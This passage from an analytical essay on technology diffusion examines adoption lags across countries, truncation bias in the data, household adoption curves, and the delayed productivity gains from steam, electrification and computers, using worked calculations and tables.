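Fink and colleagues also measure these networks by the number of people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. By this measure, the intensity of use of 4G in developing economies is 135% of that in advanced economies, and the gap that Comin and Mestieri found has apparently reversed. But people who live within range may be unable to afford a phone or a data plan. Coverage itself also remains unequal for the newest generation. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

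#### Solar power, electric cars and the choice of invention date

Solar power and electric vehicles look slow partly because Fink and colleagues date them from early prototypes. They count solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, but 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches. The lag for solar power therefore includes its gestation lag, unlike the lags for the mobile networks. WIPO's report dates the market introduction of solar power to 1983. Counting from then shortens its lag from 56 years to 27, which is still much longer than the lag for any of the mobile networks.

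For electric vehicles, Fink and colleagues start with a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973. Starting with the electric taxis that worked in New York in the 1890s would give a lag of more than a century, while starting with the modern battery cars that went on sale around 2010 would give almost none. A forecaster can't use the figure of 37 years without deciding which of these histories resembles the technology they want to forecast.

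#### The near-zero lag for generative AI

WIPO's report adds generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, to a chart of these lags. It places the lag close to zero on the grounds that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of OpenAI releasing it in November 2022. That lag is based on first users, whereas the others on the chart are based on the growth of use over many years.

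Older technologies look fast too if we count first users. Japan imported its first telephones in 1877, a year after Bell's patent, but Tokyo's public telephone exchange didn't open until 1890. Counting from ChatGPT's release also leaves out the years researchers had already spent developing language models.

Still, no earlier technology on the chart reached ordinary people in almost every country within days. WIPO attributes the speed to digital infrastructure that was already in place, since anyone with an internet connection could open the website. The same should be true of other software that runs on existing devices. We can infer much less from this case about a new kind of battery or power station, which someone has to build or import in each country.

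### How missing latecomers shorten the average

The newest lags may also be short because of right truncation, which affected Enos's list of inventions too. Data that end in 2023 leave out every country that will adopt a 2009 invention later.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that adoption lags have never changed. For every technology, they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 years, so a country that doesn't yet have the technology always has the same chance of getting it in the next year. If the data end W years after the invention, the average lag among the countries that have adopted it is

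mean completed lag = 40 − W / (e^(W/40) − 1)

For an invention of 2009, W is 14, and

40 − 14 / (e^0.35 − 1) ≈ 6.6 years

The table gives the results for four dates of invention.

| Year of invention | Years until 2023 | Share of countries that have adopted | Mean lag among them (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | 244 | 99.8% | 39.5 |
| 1876 | 147 | 97% | 36.2 |
| 1973 | 50 | 71% | 19.9 |
| 2009 | 14 | 30% | 6.6 |

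The average lag falls by more than four-fifths between the inventions of 1876 and those of 2009, even though nothing has changed. A trend fitted to these figures would show the lag shrinking at an increasing rate, much as Fink and colleagues find.

Truncation can't explain the earlier decline, however. In the example, the average lag falls by only 8% between the inventions of 1779 and 1876, because almost every country has had time to adopt both. In Fink and colleagues' data, it falls by more than half, from 117 years for spindles to 51 for the telephone. We can therefore be more confident in the fall during the nineteenth century than in the fall since 1970, even though the older data are worse.

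The real data also leave out late adopters for another reason. Comin and Hobijn included a country only if they had more than ten yearly figures for it, and their data ended in 2003. A country therefore needed internet figures from 1993 or earlier, which limits its lag to about ten years. Many African countries connected after 1993, Eritrea only in 2000. Fink and colleagues' internet results cover 43 countries, and the 99th percentile of the lags is ten years.

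If the same rule was used for mobile networks, the longest possible lag would be about 4 years for 4G and 12 for 3G, which matches the 99th percentiles. Some solar lags are longer than the rule would allow, so it can't explain everything, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2-year average for 4G as a worldwide figure.

Truncation matters most when many countries still lack the technology. If the true mean lag for 4G were 40 years, only 30% of countries would have had it by 2023, compared with 94% if the mean were 5 years. 4G networks covered roughly nine in ten of the world's people by then, so the lag must be short, even if 2 years is too low. Once nearly every country has adopted a technology, few long lags remain to be added and the bias disappears, provided that researchers include the countries that adopted last. By contrast, Fink and colleagues have figures on electric vehicles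 for only 26 countries, so the average lag for electric vehicles will rise as other countries adopt them, unless researchers choose a later invention date.

WIPO's report measures how long patents take to receive their first citation from abroad, and finds that this time has halved over the past 50 years. It counts only citations within five years. This gives old and new patents the same amount of time, which makes them easier to compare, but it excludes slower citations for both. The report also leaves out the most recent years, for which the citation data are incomplete.

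One could likewise calculate the share of all countries that have a technology within ten years of its invention. If the mean lag stayed constant at 40 years, that share would be 22% for both the telephone and 4G. Truncation could not produce a higher share for newer technologies, so a higher share would be evidence of faster arrival.

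## Spread within a country

After a technology arrives in a country, it still has to reach most of the people who could use it. The growth duration measures how long this takes, counting from 10% to 90% of the eventual level of use. One chart of technology use in American households has done a lot to persuade people that the growth duration is shrinking. The lines for the telephone and electricity climb slowly through the twentieth century, while those for the internet and the smartphone rise steeply near the right-hand edge. Our World in Data publishes an interactive version, and others, including the World Economic Forum (2018), have reproduced the chart.

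### The chart of American households

The chart covers dozens of technologies, and anyone free to pick four of them could show almost any trend. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives a typical reading of this history based on four. It puts the time to reach 80% adoption at 60 years for the landline telephone, 33 for electric power, 15 for colour television and 12 for social media, and concludes that the time is falling rapidly.

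A fairer comparison uses the same two end points for as many technologies as possible. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) gives four durations from about 10% to 90% of households. Published figures for other technologies stop at different levels, but the logistic formula can convert them. According to P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*, the internet went from 10% to 88% in 23 years. If its ceiling is 100%, then

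k = [ln(0.88/0.12) − ln(0.10/0.90)] / 23 ≈ 0.18 per year

and the growth duration, 4.39/k, is about 24 years. For television, McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013) gives three figures: 0.05% of homes in 1946, 56% in 1954 and about 90% in 1962. A logistic curve through the first two passes 10% in 1951, about 11 years before television reached 90%.

| Technology | Published figures | Years from 10% to 90% |
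|---|---|---|
| Telephone | About 10% to 90% | 66 |
| Car | About 10% to 90% | 74 |
| Electricity | 80% after 33 years, 100% after 48 | 33–48 |
| Stove | About 10% to 90% | 54 |
| Television | 0.05% in 1946, 56% in 1954, 90% in 1962 | About 11 |
| Colour television | About 10% to 90% | 19 |
| Home computer | 20% to 89% in 24 years | About 30 |
| Mobile phone | 10% to 96% in 25 years | About 20 |
| Internet | 10% to 88% in 23 years | About 24 |
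| Smartphone | Nearing 85% about ten years after passing 10% | More than 10 |

The range for electricity assumes that about a tenth of homes had it in 1908, when the series begins. The converted figures are rough because adoption doesn't exactly follow a logistic curve.

The durations drop sharply between the telephone and television, but they don't keep dropping. Television spread through American homes about twice as fast as the internet did half a century later. Radio also spread quickly, in the 1920s and 1930s. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes the telephone's slow spread to the wiring it required and radio's speed to needing none. Electricity also needed wires to every house, and cars needed better roads. The internet could start on telephone lines that companies had taken most of a century to install. The infrastructure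 a technology needed explains the durations in this table at least as well as its date does.

Smartphone adoption looks exceptionally fast only when measured over its fastest years. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift* reports that smartphones went from 10% to 40% in two and a half years, faster than anything except television. A logistic curve with that slope would reach 90% about six years after passing 10%. But at the end of 2019, about a decade after smartphones passed 10%, Tech Brew reported that they were still approaching 85% of urban and suburban adults. They had also taken most of a decade to reach the first 10%, which the growth duration doesn't include.

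Some summaries of the chart compare different stages of adoption. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States* compares the roughly 80 years the telephone took to approach saturation with the ten or so years smartphones took to reach a majority. Approaching saturation takes longer than reaching a majority, so part of the difference would exist even if both technologies had spread at the same speed.

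The chart also measures older technologies as shares of households but smartphones, tablets and social media as shares of adults, according to its notes, reproduced in KidzSearch's *Technology adoption by households in the U.S*. A couple with one smartphone therefore counts as only half equipped, even though one telephone would have counted for the whole household. This makes the adoption of recent technologies look slower than it would if measured by household, so it can't explain the apparent acceleration.

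Two omissions matter more. The chart doesn't measure intensity of use, so a home with a single electric light counts the same as one full of appliances. The table also has no durations for products that never get near 90%, such as dishwashers, which are on the chart but have stalled well short of that level.

### The dispute over household appliances

Marketing scholars have tried to settle the question with larger sets of products. In 1980 Richard Olshavsky reported in the Journal of Consumer Research that newer consumer durables had spread faster than older ones. A 1992 study in Marketing Letters fitted diffusion models to a large set of home appliances and calculated speed in several ways. Contrary to what most people in business believed, it found no relationship between speed and the year of introduction.

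Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, argued that the earlier studies had several weaknesses in method, and repeated the analysis with 31 electrical household durables sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He defined speed as the time a product takes to go from one level of ownership to a higher one, and measured it by the slope of a logistic curve. He estimated the products' curves, including their ceilings, and the trend across products in a single model. Fitting the curves first and then looking for a trend in the slopes treats each slope as exact, even when it is based on a few years of noisy data or a poor estimate of the ceiling.

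Van den Bulte found that products spread faster over time. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took an estimated 6.9 years. This is an increase in speed of about 2% a year.

He set out to describe and explain this trend, not to forecast from it, and the spread of smartphones suggests that such a forecast would have been wrong. Smartphones passed 5% in about 2007. A product of that date would have had a growth duration of about 4 years if speed had kept rising by 2% a year, or about 5 years if it had risen by the same absolute amount each decade, which fits his figures equally well. Smartphones took more than twice as long. One product is weak evidence against an average trend, especially when its spread is measured among adults rather than households, but the internet and the mobile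 phone were even further from the trend.

More importantly, Van den Bulte found that almost all the differences in speed disappeared once he allowed for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product in the sample. No trend over time remained. Surprisingly, televisions, radios and mobile phones spread faster than other products after reaching 5%, even though they required heavy investment in transmitters or other infrastructure. This is probably because much of the waiting took place before then, while companies were still building the networks. Personal computers and video recorders, which had competing technical standards early on, also spread quickly, and products of that kind appear only late in the data.

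American households did take up new appliances more quickly, but this need not mean that people had become keener on novelty. The trend is tied to conditions that can change, so if incomes stagnate, there is no reason to expect the next appliance to spread faster than the last.

The main doubt is whether data on 31 products can separate the effect of income from the effects of other changes. Purchasing power rose over most of the period, but so did advertising, consumer credit and the number of homes with enough electrical sockets, so a statistical estimate of income's effect could include theirs. Fluctuations in the economy help separate these effects because they don't rise steadily over time. Even so, the safest reading is that rising incomes and a changing mix of products are enough to explain the trend, though other explanations remain possible.

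### Seventeen hundred curves

*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that extends beyond appliances to canals, vaccines, fertiliser, power stations and many other technologies. It starts with 5,990 national series, each following one technology in one country for at least ten data points. It fits a logistic curve to each series and keeps those where the curve explains at least 95% of the variation and the steepness, k, is between 0 and 1. This leaves 1,750 series for 112 technologies. The methods section of the unedited manuscript gives different counts, 1,555 out of 5,599, but on either count more than 70% of the series are excluded.

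The upper limit on k is meant to remove implausible results, but it rules out any growth duration below 4.4 years. It would have excluded hybrid corn in Iowa, which had a k of 1.02.

Greene and colleagues report that the median growth duration fell from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for one first sold in 2011. These are the oldest and newest technologies in the data, and each figure seems to be the median across countries for a single technology. Their fitted trend is less dramatic. It adds about 0.002 to k for each later year of first sale. The average series has a k of about 0.23 and a first sale in 1900, so a straight line through that point gives

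1900: k ≈ 0.23, or about 19 years

2011: k ≈ 0.23 + 0.002 × 111 ≈ 0.45, or about 10 years

The same line gives a negative speed for 1743, which is impossible, so speed can't have risen at a constant rate throughout. Greene and colleagues find that an upward-bending curve fits better, with speed rising fastest among the newest technologies. But the upward bend depends on the quarter of dated series that cover technologies first sold after 1936.

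The year of first sale explains 27% of the variation in speed between series, or 18% if each technology counts once. Greene and colleagues also compared technologies by their traits. The table shows their median speeds converted into growth durations.

| Trait | Faster group (median years) | Slower group (median years) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple: 23 | Complex: 37 |
| Customisation | Standardised: 23 | Customised for each site or buyer: 40 |
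| Who adopts it | Individuals: 20 | Firms: 27; both firms and individuals: 37 |
| Relation to older technology | Does something new: 20 | Replaces an existing technology: 34 |
| Fuel or raw material | Needs none: 26 | Needs a supply: 37 |
| Type | Digital: 17; energy supply: 17 | Infrastructure: 55 |

Technologies also spread faster if each unit was cheap, wore out quickly or contained little material for its price, but each of these traits explains only about 7% of the variation in speed.

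Greene and colleagues expected replacements to spread faster than new kinds of technology, but found the reverse. Gross and colleagues found that replacements became widespread sooner, but mostly because they reached the market sooner, and the growth duration doesn't include the time before a technology reaches the market. Energy supply has the same median growth duration as digital technology, which is also surprising because power plants are usually large and complex. But the middle half of the energy series runs from 9 to 34 years, compared with 13 to 21 for digital, so a forecaster could be much more confident about the growth duration of a typical digital product than that of a typical energy source.

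How fast a technology spread depended less on the country than on the technology itself. Technologies spread somewhat faster in richer countries and in those with more capable governments, but a government's capability explained only 2% of the variation in speed. Research spending and public attitudes to science had no detectable effect. Technologies spread faster in democracies overall, though this wasn't true of every type of technology.

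No combination of traits, dates and countries that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Explaining 32% of the variation leaves a standard deviation 82% as large as the original (√0.68 ≈ 0.82). Knowing everything in the model about a new technology would therefore narrow the range of likely speeds by less than a fifth.

### Information technology and the countries that follow

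In *Technological progress at national level*, Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) also found that adoption had sped up over time, especially for information and communication technology (ICT). They used 27 datasets, chosen because they cover many years and regions.

Other data give this concentration in ICT less support. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Wagenvoort (2026) used the same collection to check the claim in a doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. The median steepness was 0.34 for ICT and 0.21 for everything else, or growth durations of about 17 and 28 years on the slightly lopsided S-curve that Wagenvoort prefers to the logistic. The gap is large, but with only ten ICT technologies in the sample, it could easily have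 arisen by chance. When Wagenvoort left out technologies from before 1900, the remaining non-ICT technologies had sped up about as much as ICT had.

ICT probably spreads faster than most technologies, since Greene and colleagues' much larger sample of digital series gives the same 17 years. It is much less certain that its speed of spread has also been rising faster.

Tankwa and colleagues also found that countries that adopt a technology early often take longer to spread it than those that start later. Later adopters can copy what worked elsewhere, and others have already taken much of the risk. Grubler and colleagues made the same point about fast energy transitions, and Britain's quick switch to bronze also fits this pattern. Hybrid corn doesn't. It was less profitable in Alabama than in Iowa, and Alabama started later and took twice as long. Starting late seems to help only if the technology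 suits the place as well as it suited the early adopters.

A country that adopts a technology later may spread it faster and still finish behind earlier adopters. If one country starts in 1950 and takes 40 years, and another starts in 1975 and takes 25, the second finishes ten years later. Tankwa and colleagues find that the order in which countries adopt ICT has become more rigid. Technologies spread faster in growing economies and more slowly in countries with large populations.

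The follower effect also makes acceleration harder to measure. Records of nineteenth-century technologies come disproportionately from the countries that industrialised first, while records of mobile phones or vaccines cover almost every country. Newer technologies will then appear to spread faster partly because more of their data series come from followers. Greene and colleagues still found acceleration when they used one median per technology. This stops technologies with many series from dominating, but the median for an old technology may still be based on a few pioneers and the median for a new one on a hundred followers.

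### A changing mix of technologies

The kinds of technology in the samples have changed too. Recent ones include more small, cheap, standardised goods that connect to existing networks. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and more radical. One reason they give is record-keeping. Nobody was likely to compile yearly national figures for a minor gadget in 1850, but digital records now make it easy to track even trivial products.

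The changing mix alone could produce a large trend. Suppose that personal goods have always had a growth duration of 20 years and infrastructure has always had one of 55, in line with the medians above. If personal goods make up a fifth of the older technologies in a sample and four-fifths of the newer ones, the average duration is

older: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 55 = 48 years

newer: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 55 = 27 years

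The average falls by more than 40%, although neither kind of technology has become any faster.

When Greene and colleagues compared technologies of similar unit cost, firms adopted them faster than individuals did. Individuals seem faster in the data as a whole because they mostly buy cheaper technologies. Unit cost could also explain any apparent effect of the year of first sale, since newer technologies in the data tend to cost less per unit (a correlation of −0.5).

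The year still predicted speed when Greene and colleagues held unit cost constant, and again when they did the same for material use and for lifetime. It also did so in a model that held constant unit cost, the type of government and the government's capability. The changing mix of technologies is therefore unlikely to account for the whole trend. Because government capability is closely correlated with national income (0.88), the model that includes it is also some evidence against income, Van den Bulte's leading explanation.

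It could still account for much of it. Except in that last model, Greene and colleagues held the traits constant one at a time, and a modern product can differ from an old one in several ways at once. A smartphone is cheaper than a railway, but it is also standardised and short-lived and needs no new track. More importantly, they did not record whether a technology can use an existing network. The history of American households suggests that this may matter more than any trait they did record.

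Van den Bulte's study reduces the problem of comparing unlike technologies by staying within one class of goods, electrical appliances. The appliances of 1980 were much more like those of 1946 than smartphones are like canals, and their growth duration still halved. But even appliances changed over that period, and he needed those changes to explain the trend.

Whether the changing mix of technologies distorts a forecast depends on what is being forecast. An estimate of how quickly a typical new product will spread should reflect the mix, because small goods that use existing networks are more common now. But a forecaster studying a particular technology already knows what kind it is. The pooled trend is too fast for a new design of power station or a hydrogen pipeline, because it includes phones and social media, which spread more quickly.

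Telephones and electricity spread slowly partly because companies had to build the networks that later helped televisions and the internet spread quickly. If the time spent building a network is counted only against the first technology that uses it, society will seem to have become better at adopting technology when later ones spread faster. A technology that needs a new network would be a harder test of that ability, but recent samples contain few such technologies.

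### Curves that never finished

These samples leave out failures, as the lists of famous inventions do. Greene and colleagues relied on public adoption figures, which statisticians seldom collect for products that failed. Failures are missing among both old and new technologies, so their absence doesn't obviously create a trend.

The absence of slow technologies that are still spreading is a bigger problem for the trend. Wagenvoort's sample includes only technologies with a nearly complete S-curve, so right truncation affects it as it affected the adoption lags. In this sample, the curves are about 1% steeper for each year later that the data begin, and the starting year explains 48% of the variation in steepness. Wagenvoort warns that the missing slow technologies may be responsible for this trend.

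The trend is almost as steep, at 0.9% a year, when Wagenvoort dates each technology by the midpoint of its growth instead of its start. But the date then explains only 24% of the variation, and using the midpoint doesn't eliminate truncation. A technology that reached its midpoint in 2010 still had to complete its growth within about 15 years to be included.

Greene and colleagues require a good fit but not a finished curve, so some of their newer series may still be climbing. For those, the ceiling has to be estimated. Wagenvoort's simulations show that standard methods tend to underestimate it, sometimes even with 30% of the curve already visible. Too low a ceiling can make growth look faster, as with hybrid corn, but estimates of steepness were much less biased in the same simulations, so this error probably adds only a little to the measured acceleration.

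The requirement for a good fit may have a larger effect. It excludes technologies that levelled off and then grew again, and those whose use kept rising without following an S-shape. Their growth durations would be very long or impossible to define. A second period of growth takes decades to appear, so the requirement can exclude an old technology for this reason but not yet a new one. A technology of the 1990s that seems to have levelled off may be only partway through its growth.

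## Reorganising work around a technology

In the 1890s, a textile mill could replace its steam engine with an electric motor and keep almost everything else the same, including its machines, belts, building and way of working. Adoption figures would count this mill as electrified because they record who has a technology, not whether they have reorganised work around it. Reorganisation can require new buildings, skills, job designs, technical standards and ways of making money. It matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers, which are useful across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Economists use the term "co-invention" for the changes that users must work out for themselves. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that the cost of co-invention differs from firm to firm.

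Nobody can directly observe when a reorganisation ends, so economists look for its effect on productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example in a 1990 paper comparing the electric dynamo with the computer. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

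*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory power system that had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

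Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, and for the next decade they mostly just replaced the engine with a motor. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This let the mill draw power from a dam some distance away, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while the others kept working. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this lowered total costs by less than 1%.

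Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. Its main advantage was removing the shafts. Without them, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and let in more light. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising the experience of enthusiastic early users, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

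Unit drive also changed factory buildings. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe how firms moved to single-storey factories. These could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support the shafts, and materials could flow through them in a line from end to end.

### Why the gains came in the 1920s

The table shows Devine's figures for electricity's share of the power driving machinery in American factories, alongside the productivity figures he quotes, which are rescaled so that 1899 is 100.

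| Year | Electric share of power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity's share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, and output per hour rose by 12%. In the next decade the share rose by 25 points and output per hour by 72%, so the spread of electric power can't explain the difference by itself. Devine infers from engineering journals and textbooks that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, which fits the timing of the gains.

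The share for 1929 partly reflects the reorganisation. It measures motor capacity, and a factory that switched from group to unit drive needed several times more capacity to run the same machines. Electricity was also still replacing other power sources, since the capacity of steam and water drive fell by about 30% in the 1920s.

David and Wright attribute the long delay largely to old factories, which were still serviceable and therefore unprofitable to replace. One Maine shoe factory drove its line shafts with electric motors until 1962. But old factories can't be the whole explanation, because manufacturers had also built a great deal of new plant without getting the productivity gains. The capital stock of American manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so at least two-thirds of it, by value, was less than 20 years old when the productivity surge began.

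Factories lacked several things they needed for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to take individual motors. The cheapest motors ran on alternating current, but their speed was hard to vary, so they suited factories only once machines had become more specialised. Electricity was also expensive until large power stations and regional networks brought the price down. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought electricity for 57% of it. Factory owners also had to know how to use the motors. From 1905, Detroit's electricity company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge.

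The labour market changed at the same time. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright think this reinforced the effect of electrification, because the new factories needed reliable workers who could learn a series of routines.

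Electrification explains only part of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, up from 0.5% in the previous two decades. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, uses David and Wright's estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points of this growth, or half of the acceleration. The estimate comes from comparing industries that adopted unit drive to different extents, so it may include the effects of other improvements those industries made. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, and found that those that electrified increased their productivity relative to those that didn't.

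### Steam was slow for a different reason

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did little for British productivity until after 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker.

| Period | Steam engines in industry (percentage points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
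| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each kind of capital by its share of national income. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income, so

contribution = 0.004 × 3.9 ≈ 0.02 percentage points a year

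Even a fast-growing technology adds little to economic growth while it is a small part of the economy. Crafts then added the gains from cheaper steam power, which were about zero in those three decades.

Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. Steam was slow mainly because the engines were expensive to run, so the difference doesn't show that people had become twice as fast at reorganising their work. A horsepower cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power was often cheaper. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers had learned to build safe high-pressure engines, which used 60% less coal than Watt's.

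Factories didn't need much reorganisation to use steam. Devine points out that manufacturers kept the same system of shafts and belts when they switched from water to steam. Most of steam's 80 years therefore belong to its formative phase, while reorganisation took up much of electricity's 40. So the fall from 80 to 40 years doesn't show that reorganisation became quicker.

### Computers compared with electricity

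In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew slowly between 1974 and 1990, by about 1.4% a year. Growth rose to 2.4% a year in 1996–2001, and the faster growth lasted until about 2004.

Crafts argues that Solow's paradox came from unrealistic expectations. By his figures, information and communication technology already accounted for half of American labour productivity growth in 1974–90. It contributed about 0.7 percentage points a year to economic growth, compared with 0.6 for electricity in 1899–1929 and 0.3 for steam in 1830–60. Part of its lead over electricity comes from better statistics, since official American price indices allow for improvements in the quality of computers. Crafts estimates that without this adjustment the two technologies would have contributed similar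 amounts.

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) likewise describes the gains from computers as unusually fast. But the early gains that Crafts measured came from producing computers more cheaply and from firms buying more of them. He found no clear evidence that computers had brought further gains before the mid-1990s like those factories made in the 1920s by reorganising, and in 2001 he thought computers had probably still not matched those gains. His figures show that computers affected growth early, but they don't show that firms reorganised quickly.

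In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) made the most direct comparison of electricity and information technology. They started each era when the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity, measured by horsepower, and 1971 for information technology, measured by capital stock. They ended an era when adoption levelled off. Electricity reached that point in about 1929, after 35 years, while information technology was still spreading when their data ended, 32 years after its start. Its adoption kept accelerating for about 26 years, compared with 11 for electricity, and they concluded that it was spreading more slowly among firms. American households, however, took up personal computers about as fast as they had taken up electricity.

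This is surprising because computers became cheaper much faster than electricity did. Relative to other prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000 in 40 years. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may have slowed adoption, because a firm that expects much cheaper computers next year has a reason to wait.

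Only the timing of the two curves is comparable, because electricity could supply nearly all of a factory's power, but computers will never be nearly all of a firm's capital. Adoption can level off before or after firms have finished reorganising, so the start of the productivity surge is a better marker for the interval that matters here.

| Technology | Start | Productivity gains begin | Years |
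|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1830–50 | 61–81 |
| Electricity, US | Edison begins selling power, 1882 | 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity, US | 1% of use in the median industry, 1894 | 1919 | 25 |
| Computers, US | A mainframe predicts the presidential election, 1952 | 1995 | 43 |
| Computers, US | 1% of use in the median industry, 1971 | 1995 | 24 |

The wait was about as long for computers as for electricity when counted from the 1% mark, and slightly longer when counted from early commercial use. The 1995 date for computers may also be too early, because about a third of American productivity growth in 1996–2001 came from the industries that made computers and related equipment, not from the firms that used them. If the gains from reorganisation mostly came later, the wait for computers was longer still. Two cases are too few to rule out a trend towards faster reorganisation,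 but they provide no evidence of one.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures. Statisticians calculate the growth of total factor productivity as whatever growth in output they can't attribute to capital or labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

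When a firm buys a computer, the purchase counts as investment. Its staff also create something of lasting value when they spend months redesigning their work or training each other to use the computer, but this mostly isn't counted.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells £10 million of goods a year. For four years it assigns five of them to redesigning the work, and annual sales fall to £9.5 million. The same number of people seem to be producing 5% less, because the redesign doesn't count as output. When the five return to their old jobs, the better organisation raises sales to £11 million, and measured productivity jumps by 16%, which is too high because some of the extra sales are a return on about £2 million of redesign that never counted as capital. Measured productivity first falls below the true level and then grows too fast, so a graph of the error looks like a letter J. The error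 disappears in the long run, when the firm spends just enough on reorganisation to maintain what it has built.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from stock prices. If a company with an extra dollar of computers is worth several dollars more to investors, they treat the excess as the value of the training and redesign that came with the computers. They find that American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap was still growing, which in their model means firms were still investing heavily in reorganisation, mainly around software, 65 years after that election forecast.

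The J-curve does little to explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, counts slowdowns in 27 of 32 rich countries. The widening of the gap from 11.3% to 15.9% adds only

(1.159 / 1.113)^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 0.3% a year

to American growth after 2004. The correction raises growth before 2004 as well, so it accounts for even less of the difference between the two periods.

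Stock prices are also an imperfect guide to hidden investment, because investors may value a technology company highly when it has little competition or when they are too optimistic. This matters for forecasting, since weak productivity growth after a new technology arrives could mean either that firms are making investments that will pay off later or that the technology is disappointing. The productivity figures look the same in both cases, so a forecaster who assumes a J-curve can explain away bad results for decades.

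### Do later technologies have less to reorganise?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, uses steam and electricity to argue that large transitions are slow. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but it could do little except pump water out of mines. It moved back and forth instead of turning a wheel, burned a great deal of coal and was far too heavy for a vehicle. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become widespread in factories, and about a hundred in ships and locomotives. Someone who saw Newcomen's engine and predicted that engines would soon replace horses would have been wrong. Horses at first became more numerous, because people needed them to carry goods to and from the railways, and farmers were still ploughing with them two centuries after Newcomen.

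Crawford argues that engineers have to improve a new technology, adapt it to one use after another, and often redesign whole systems around it. Each step takes time, and he expects the transition to AI to take decades for the same reasons.

Crawford's longest duration, two centuries, depends on a generous end point. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, and tractors became common only after the invention of the internal combustion engine, so the figure measures how long it took to replace horses rather than how long it took to exploit steam. He also chose two of the most far-reaching technologies in history, which are a suitable reference class for another technology on that scale but not for most inventions.

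One reply is that later technologies can use what was built for earlier ones. Computers could use the existing electricity supply and telephone lines, and the firms that bought them already had experience managing large changes.

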